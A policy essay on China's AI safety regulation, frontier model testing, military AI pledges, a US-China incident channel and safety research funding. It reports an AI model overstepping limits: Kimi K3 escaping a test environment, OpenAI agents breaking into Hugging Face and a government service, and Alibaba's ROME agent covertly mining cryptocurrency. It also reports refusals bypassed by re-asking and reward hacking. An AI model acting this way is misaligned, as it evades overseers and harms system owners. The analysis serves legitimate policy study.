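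In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They explain how to classify and grade incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The same issue found that the AI clause legislators had added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for developers.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. They promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, maintain safety teams and study frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026.

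The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is much closer to what a catastrophic-risk law would need. It defines "red lines", outcomes that developers must never allow, and "yellow lines", early signs that a model is approaching them. A developer whose model reaches a yellow line is supposed to add safeguards before continuing, but no company has to adopt the framework. In the lab's first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

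Legal scholars would go further. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against them. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want frontier safety standards and a way to hold people accountable for extreme risks. Nanjing University's shorter draft relies more on lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The abilities it treats as high-risk include "social mobilization", a familiar concern of Chinese censors.

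The legislature shows no hurry to adopt any of these drafts. Two state media articles argued in April 2026 that the conditions for a single AI law "are not ripe". In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research on broader legislation. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, described plans for safety standards covering both development and deployment but gave no timetable.

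| Document | Who must comply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies serving the public in China | CAC, which can refuse registration |
| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Universities, institutes and companies | Ethics committees and ministries |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Developers, as official guidance | CAC and other agencies, mostly by persuasion |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and CAC warnings | Nobody | Nobody |
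| Emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Company commitments, 2024 | The 17 signatories, by promise only | The alliance, without penalties |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Developers that choose to adopt it | The developers themselves |
| Expert drafts of an AI law | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the pattern as a choice by the CAC not to rush out more binding rules after those on generative AI, and to keep its influence through TC260 instead. TC260's work has sped up. It set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and in May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

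### How Chinese models perform

Most recently, ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 October and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. This should last longer than a trained refusal, because a user who downloads the weights would have to teach the model the missing skills. But Moonshot kept the model's general coding ability, which is also useful for hacking, and only outside tests could show how much the change reduced the model's hacking ability.

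Concordia AI runs the broadest Chinese effort at such tests, its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model one score for dangerous abilities and another for safety, then combines them in a risk index. In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform tests American models as well as Chinese ones, so these trends don't describe Chinese models alone.

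Also in August, Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute had tested the model in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

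The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies.

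The American models were more dangerous in these tests. However, the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and on simulated networks. The two Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

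Public results for biology are scarcer and older. According to a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published in translation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. R1 dates from January 2025, and a high score on written questions does not show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help.

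Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for regulators because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. If China's leaders share that view, they could be sincerely worried about cyber attacks but have little interest in testing whether models can escape control.

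### What a binding rule would contain

A useful rule would first need to specify which models it covers. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A model built like DeepSeek V4-Pro would reach that level after training on about 34 trillion tokens, which is realistic for a leading developer. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs could stay under any such limit, so regulators would also need the power to cover a model that does unusually well on a short screening test.

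The rule would have to name the hazards: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and behaviour by the model such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines. A requirement that models be "safe and controllable" would be too vague, because officials could apply the phrase to almost anything. For each hazard, testers would measure what the model can do with its refusals removed and how well its safeguards work in normal use. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the measurement without refusals would matter much more.

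The number of attempts also matters. If a model completes an attack once in ten tries, as Kimi K3 did, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of seeing no success. The tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At the price UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 29 full runs of the simulated attack would cost about $1,300. Expert labour would add a good deal to the cost, but testing would still be cheap compared with training the model.

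Developers should test a model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. An agent with access to a company's code and servers could cause trouble before customers have access to it. Developers can't run every test at that stage, but they could show that the agent stays within its permissions and that staff can shut it down.

China has several possible testers, but none is clearly independent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also promotes Chinese AI, and it publishes results without naming the models. Companies do not have to reach a set score on the benchmark before launching a model. By July, the authorities had started building another state-led benchmark, aimed at concerns such as data leaks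 and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group, directs Shanghai AI Lab, which develops its own models. One of his deputies comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts widely regard as part of the Ministry of State Security. If that centre found that a model excelled at finding vulnerabilities, it might be more interested in using the model than in stopping it. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. This centre could be more independent if the companies had no vote on their own models.

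The tester would need access to training records as well as the finished model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee has an interest in this conclusion because it wants Americans to use American models, but the problem applies to any country's models. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside assessments. A binding rule would make these assessments compulsory and prevent developers from choosing a lenient examiner.

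Finally, a regulator must be able to stop a model that fails the tests, even if a company is already using it internally, and to punish a developer that hides results. A fixed fine would do little to deter a company as large as Alibaba. China's personal data law, which allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover, would be a better precedent.

### Licences and state control

The Chinese government has reasons to license frontier models that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Licensing lets officials see what companies are building before the public does, delay one company to help another, or demand favours in return for approval. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had stalled an application by Apple and Alibaba to launch AI features on iPhones in China, amid a trade dispute with the United States.

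Beijing will also hurt a leading company for the sake of control. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's largest ride-hailing service, days after it sold shares in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. Investors lost a great deal of money, though the case had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A binding safety test that hurt a leading AI company would therefore not by itself show that the government was concerned about such risk.

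A new licence would give the state little extra control over public chatbots, because the CAC can already refuse to register them. It would add more control over models that companies publish for download or use only internally, where the present measures are weak. These are also the cases in which a safety rule would add the most protection, so a stricter rule would unfortunately increase state control along with safety.

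The details of the rule would help show whether the government wants leverage over companies or wants to prevent a disaster. A government seeking leverage should prefer vague standards, secret results and wide discretion, since a company that knows exactly how to pass has less reason to do favours for officials. A government trying to prevent a disaster gains from clear pass marks, because developers can then fix their models in advance. It should also want the same tests for models built for the police and the armed forces.

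### The first refusal

Suppose Beijing would lose 0.5 units from a law on frontier testing, through administration and annoyed companies, and gain 2 units, 1 from goodwill abroad and 1 from control at home. Any government would enact it. Now suppose the best Chinese model fails a test, and Beijing would lose 4 units by holding it back for three months. A positioning government gains only the same 2 units from enforcing the law, for a net loss of 2, so it waives the result. A worried government also values the lower risk at 5 units, so it comes out 3 ahead and enforces the law.

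The delay could easily set China back that much. If the best Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, a three-month delay would put them 7 to 10 months behind, and China would lose most of the ground it has gained since 2025. It would lose much less if officials stopped only one company while a rival released a similar model. Blocking a minor start-up's model would set China back very little, if at all, and would be a convenient way to show that the law would be enforced.

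Schaefer describes Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases", but she attributes it to the same contest for global influence that she sees behind the World AI Cooperation Organization. On that view, a government can accept a short delay for commercial reasons, because an embarrassing failure would put customers off. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a leading model because of a catastrophic risk.

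A worried government might also refuse few models, because developers who expect strict tests will fix their models before submitting them. Moonshot removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro even without a law requiring such tests. A year without refusals therefore wouldn't prove that the tests are a sham. Observers could learn more from what officials do when a model is known to have failed.

In the table, the observer again starts 30 percent confident that Beijing is worried. In the second row, a testing law is in force, and in the third, officials have also published a leading model's failure on a test for a catastrophic hazard.

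| Action | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacts a law naming catastrophic hazards | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 38% | 20% |
| Delays a leading model without giving a reason | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 41% | 26% |
| Delays a leading model after a published failure | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |

The unexplained delay is only slightly better evidence than the law, because censorship, trade or a quarrel with the company's founder could also explain it. After a published failure, a delay would roughly double the observer's confidence, while a waiver would cut it to a third. A government feigning concern would therefore try not to publish failures at all, so a law requiring publication would be better evidence of concern than one that left the choice to officials.

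Foreign testers could check part of this without Beijing's help. Most leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so UK AISI can test them soon after release. If the CAC had passed a model as unable to carry out a network attack and British testers then saw it complete one, outsiders would know that the Chinese test was poor or that officials had ignored its result. Zhou has called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. If they also shared their methods, it would be easier to tell whether the test or the officials were at fault.

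## Disclosing military uses of AI and AI accidents

British testers can download Kimi K3, but not the software that steers a Chinese military drone, and they can't watch an agent misbehave inside a Chinese company's data centre. Outsiders depend largely on Beijing and Chinese companies to disclose military uses of AI and AI accidents. Because disclosure would give rivals useful information, it could be good evidence that China is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Most of China's promises so far have been too general to put it at much of a disadvantage.

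### What China has said and signed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed, in a single sentence, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it. China agreed four months after suspending nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so it seems to have treated this issue separately from its wider dispute with the United States.

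The sentence the two presidents agreed to covers the decision to fire but not the systems that inform it. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards a posture that would let it launch its missiles while an enemy's were still in flight. If software raised a false alarm, a Chinese commander with a few minutes to decide would still be in control, as the presidents agreed, but might have little chance of spotting the mistake.

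Xi may have gone further when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also described the pledge more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under that version, a commander could send a swarm of drones into battle and let them choose every target without breaking the pledge.

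The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. Beijing can more easily disown a pledge it has not put in its own words. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

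China has endorsed general statements on military AI more readily than specific ones. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it joined about 60 countries in a broad call for responsible military use of AI. It did not endorse the more detailed document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, or the principles that 35 of 85 countries accepted in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña principles either. At the United Nations, China abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to have the secretary-general collect views on lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, it supported a looser resolution on military AI.

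China says it would ban some autonomous weapons. In 2022 it described the unacceptable kind as lethal, free of human intervention, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China asks states to be prudent with military AI, keep weapons under human control and refrain from using AI to seek absolute military superiority. The United States is the country most likely to achieve such superiority, so the last request would benefit China whether or not its leaders fear accidents. The paper does not explain what rules China's own armed forces follow.

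### What the armed forces are building

"Intelligentised" warfare has been an official goal of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), since at least 2019. In 2021 CSET researchers found 343 AI contracts in a sample of the PLA's purchase records and estimated that it was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence. Researchers linked to the PLA later adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama to process intelligence. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model, and that September the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft and submarines through Beijing.

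Purchase records and parades show what the PLA wants to own or display, but they reveal little about what it lets machines do without human approval. China could also build drones and keep people in charge of them, so these programmes don't prove that its statements are insincere.

Chinese officers have their own reasons to be careful with AI. When CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts in 2024, it found many worries that military AI was untrustworthy or easy for an enemy to fool. A weapon that fails is a problem for any army, so even a government that was only positioning itself would favour human control over military AI, as it would over nuclear launches.

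### Four steps the military could take

The easiest step would be to publish a policy on human control of weapons. The Pentagon published one in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. China could publish a similar policy within a week and word it as vaguely as it wanted.

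An explanation of how the PLA enforces its policy would be harder to fake. Beijing would name the office that reviews a weapon, the tests the weapon must pass and the people who can reject it, which would reveal something about how the PLA works. It would also constrain itself a little, since a leak or a defector could later show that officers had ignored the procedure.

Talks between the two militaries would demand more of China, because its officers would have to answer questions they had not written themselves. People who have done the work can discuss it in detail, as Sheehan argues about safety officials. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman said in a Brookings podcast (2026) that these talks rested on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. Godek and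 Elmgren suggest in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that official talks on military AI could use existing defence channels, such as the regular meetings on safety at sea.

In September 2026 the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The text, published in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), does not mention AI. Even if the militaries add AI later, Beijing may suspend the military talks, as it often does to show displeasure. It would be a better sign of concern about AI risk if China kept its officers talking about AI through a dispute over Taiwan.

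Observers at weapons tests would see the most, and might learn how far a drone's sensors reach and what causes it to make mistakes. But armies also like to look strong, and Chinese companies already demonstrate weapons to foreign buyers at air shows, so a successful demonstration before invited guests could be closer to advertising than sacrifice. A test would reveal more if the observers could choose the conditions, for example by cutting the radio link to see whether the drone stopped, but even a very worried government would rarely allow that. China would find it harder still to let inspectors into its military computing sites.

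### The dialogue and the incident channel

Official contact on AI accidents resumed in 2026. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official dialogue was in May 2024 and that Xi and Trump agreed to start a new one in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

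Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The negotiators, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, have no military command. In the same round of talks they were arranging tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, which gave Beijing a commercial reason to be agreeable about AI.

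China's foreign ministry listed eight outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington in a text of 26 September, with AI seventh. Its three sentences on AI cover the dialogue, the incident channel and another exchange scheduled for November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the same things but called the technology "super intelligence", and that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

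Bessent expected the November talks to go further. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the new dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models. EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not list that subject. It is unclear whether the November talks took place. Xiong's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them, but officials could have met without publicity. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

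### What a notification would contain

The US and Chinese governments have not published a form for reporting AI accidents, so the best guide is proposals from people close to the talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account), says the two countries must settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report. Its example is a model that escapes its developers' control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, quoted by Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also wants named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents.

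*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends that reporting be voluntary. The channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, and leave attacks by either state to other channels. A voluntary system is easier to agree on, but Beijing could join without ever reporting an incident.

A Chinese state outlet's support for penalties for failing to report AI incidents is mildly encouraging. But American companies have the stronger models, and two of the best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI's systems. Its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and another of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If Beijing expects most reports to come from the United States, strict reporting rules would give it information about American models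 while requiring it to give up little. A cap on compute offers a similar side benefit to a country with few chips.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China joined after the Chernobyl disaster, is a precedent for what an AI accident notice could contain. It requires a state to give the time, place and nature of an accident that may send radiation across a border. A comparable AI notice would describe what the system did, when it started, which networks it reached, and whether it was still running. It should also explain how the recipient can recognise and block the system.

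Chinese law might hinder the last item. Since 2021, companies have had to report software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and may not share undisclosed ones with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a runaway model found a new flaw in a widely used program, a full account of the accident would include that flaw, which Chinese intelligence officers might prefer to keep to themselves.

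The Chinese government would probably know about a serious AI accident. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, though the rules might not cover an AI failure that harmed no network. If the government didn't tell the United States about a large accident, the omission would more likely be deliberate than an oversight.

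### When nobody answered

American officials have good reason to doubt that a new hotline would work in a crisis. The two presidents have had one since 1998. In May 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week later. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to speak to him.

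The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used such lines, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. It did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

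Some of these silences were deliberate. Refusing a call is a way to show anger, and Chinese officers have long argued that a reliable hotline would let American ships and planes take more risks near China's coast. Other silences probably came from caution, because nobody below the top leadership wanted to speak before the leaders had decided what to say. Both reasons would still apply if China feared AI accidents, so an unanswered call about AI would be weaker evidence of indifference than it might seem.

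The case most like an AI accident is the balloon that drifted across the United States in early 2023. According to Beijing, it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. If that was true, an early warning would have helped both governments, but Beijing gave its explanation after the Pentagon had announced the balloon's presence. When American forces shot the balloon down, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. If it was a spy balloon, as Washington said, Beijing had more to hide, but it could also have more to hide if an AI system escaped from a Chinese security agency.

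Reporting its own accident over an AI hotline would be harder for China than answering a call, which is mostly what the old hotlines tested.

### Which reports would be telling

Suppose that Beijing loses 4 units by reporting a serious failure, because the report is embarrassing and gives a rival clues about how a Chinese model works. Reporting also earns 1 unit of goodwill. If the model has already spread to American hospitals, Washington may mistake the accident for an attack, and avoiding retaliation is worth 4 units to any government. A positioning government then gains 1 unit overall by reporting, so it reports. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that both sides were motivated to manage a cross-border crisis. They have that motive whether or not either of them is worried about catastrophic AI risk in general.

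Suppose the failure never left a Chinese data centre and no foreigner has noticed it. The positioning government has no retaliation to avoid, so it would lose 3 units by reporting and would keep quiet. A worried government might report, because developers elsewhere could then check their own models for the same fault. If it valued that at 4 units, reporting would leave it 1 unit better off. But it could get much of the safety benefit by fixing the fault and quietly warning other Chinese companies, so even worried governments would often stay silent.

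At least one Chinese company has publicly reported this kind of failure. An Alibaba team's technical paper on its ROME model reported that during training the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The paper is good evidence that some Chinese engineers take such behaviour seriously and that the state does not always stop them from saying so. It is weaker evidence about the leadership, because the leadership did not write it. It would be new for China to issue an official notice about such a failure in a leading model within days, with enough detail for others to test it.

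In the table, an observer again starts 30 percent confident that Beijing is worried. The last two rows are for cases where a serious incident has occurred.

| Disclosure | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a policy on human control of weapons | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 36% | 24% |
| Explains how the PLA enforces it | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 52% | 25% |
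| Keeps military AI talks going through a crisis | 35% | 15% | 2.3 | 50% | 25% |
| Invites observers to a test that it has staged | 8% | 4% | 2 | 46% | 29% |
| Agrees to an incident channel | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% | 18% |
| Reports an incident that has reached foreign networks | 75% | 55% | 1.4 | 37% | 19% |
| Reports in detail a failure that no foreigner had noticed | 25% | 3% | 8.3 | 78% | 25% |

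China has already agreed to a channel, which is worth about 3 percentage points. The 25 percent at the bottom right applies when outsiders learn of the failure later, for example through a leak. If they never learn of it, they can't tell a concealed accident from a year without accidents, so they shouldn't lower their estimate.

### Secrecy and the weaker side

Chinese strategists have a reasonable argument against such disclosures. A weaker military hides its strengths so that a stronger one can't plan around them, and hides its weaknesses so that nobody exploits them. China has long been vague about the size and location of its nuclear forces for this reason. Even if China's leaders were terrified of AI accidents, they might still refuse to tell the Pentagon how their drones fail. They could also reasonably fear that the US government would use an accident report to justify further restrictions.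 In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

This reply is convincing when applied to observers at tests and accidents inside military systems. It is much less convincing when applied to a published policy, since a rule about who must approve an attack need not reveal any missile's range. Britain published its principles for military AI in 2022, although its armed forces are far smaller than China's. Britain has American protection and China doesn't, but it is hard to see how an enemy would exploit knowing that a Chinese officer has to approve a strike. A published policy might help an enemy if it revealed that strikes don't need an officer's approval.

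Secrecy also creates a risk that should concern a government worried about AI. If Washington knows nothing about how the PLA controls its AI, it has more reason to treat a malfunction as an action Beijing ordered. And the need for military secrecy doesn't justify hiding the failure of a commercial chatbot used by millions of people. If such a model copied itself out of a company's test environment and Beijing hid this from Washington after promising to report it, the need to protect a weaker army would be a poor excuse.

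## Paying for safety research on a large scale

China could fund AI safety research without revealing anything about its weapons or accidents, and without U.S. cooperation. The results could make models safer in every country. But China's government is rich enough to spend a lot on this research without giving up much, and outsiders don't know how much it spends now.

### What the public figures cover

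The best public figures on China's AI safety research cover the number of papers, not the amount spent. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarises Concordia AI's July report on the state of AI safety in China. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, the state-backed laboratory that helped write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, co-authored about one paper in ten.

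That is a rise of 58 percent in ten months, but comparing two single months is weak evidence of a trend, since researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. At least some of the work concerns catastrophic hazards. Concordia AI has pointed to Chinese papers on making AI models of proteins safe and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

Nobody has published a figure for the money behind these papers. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics don't list AI safety separately. It is also hard to tell how much of public laboratories' budgets goes to safety, because some, such as Shanghai AI Lab, build models as well as test them.

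The paper count allows a crude estimate of spending. At April's pace, Chinese groups would publish 684 papers a year. If an average paper cost between $100,000 and $300,000 in salaries and computing, the total would be about $68 million to $205 million a year. Both per-paper figures are guesses, and the estimate leaves out safety work that companies never publish.

### An association without a laboratory

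The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official-looking counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became interested in AI safety in the late 2010s. The subject gained standing in China after prominent Chinese experts took part in the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

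CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to argue for development against the safety experts. The leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

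It is unclear whether the association has staff or money of its own. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its members remain separate, so any research money probably stays in their budgets. As of mid-2025 it mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues regard its experts as genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk but think the government backs it mostly to take part in global discussions. A coalition that borrows its offices is a cheap way to do that. If Beijing gave the association a large budget and its own testers, observers would have more reason to think the leadership shared the experts' concern.

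Chinese companies repeated their safety commitments under the association's name in July 2025, though DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Some had also signed international commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, although compliance was also uneven among companies from other countries.

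### ByteDance's new department

In July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying rules rather than a research priority. Three months later, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became a partial exception when its AI research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team. The team will work on misuse, unintended model behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Shanghai newspaper The Paper called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

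ByteDance's AI safety team is hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), ByteDance's Seed unit promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. The computing could cost much more than the salaries. Ten researchers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, while 1,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million a year.

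But promises of computing power are easy to break. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and Fortune then reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Outsiders will be able to judge ByteDance's team better when it publishes experiments that need a lot of chips. Even then, those experiments will be stronger evidence of ByteDance's concern about AI risk than of the Chinese government's.

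A department's name is also a poor guide to how much it spends on safety. In August ByteDance reportedly created a separate department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team and whose work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. A government that wanted to report a high national total could count the department's entire budget as spending on safety research.

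### One percent and five percent

Estimates of Chinese AI spending vary with what they include. The largest Chinese technology firms spent less than $40 billion on AI in 2025. That year, Bank of America forecast that China's total capital spending on AI, including government spending, would reach as much as $98 billion. The table shows 1 and 5 percent of each figure.

| Measure of Chinese AI spending in 2025 | Total | 1 percent | 5 percent |
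|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology firms | $40 billion | $400 million | $2 billion |
| All capital spending (upper forecast) | $98 billion | $980 million | $4.9 billion |

The crude estimate of current safety research, $68 million to $205 million, is between 0.17 and 0.5 percent of the smaller total. To reach 1 percent, China would have to at least double its safety spending, and perhaps increase it sixfold. In a 2023 statement, Yao and other scientists called on AI developers to devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety.

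Foreign figures are also incomplete, because American developers don't publish what they spend on safety. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million (about $125 million) in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. A Chinese programme of $400 million a year would therefore be large by the standards of public and charitable funding, and one of $2 billion would be enormous.

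### Why a large budget would prove little

China could easily afford $2 billion. It spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, on all research and development in 2024, so the programme would cost about 0.4 percent of that. The money would mostly go to Chinese universities, companies and engineers.

Local governments might compete to host the laboratories. Graylin says that China's regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A new safety institute would help with at least jobs and innovation, so local leaders could want one even if they weren't worried about AI risk.

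Safety research also improves products. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Such an agent could become dangerous as it grows more capable, and it already frustrates customers who want working software. Seed says that safety will determine whether its models can be deployed at scale.

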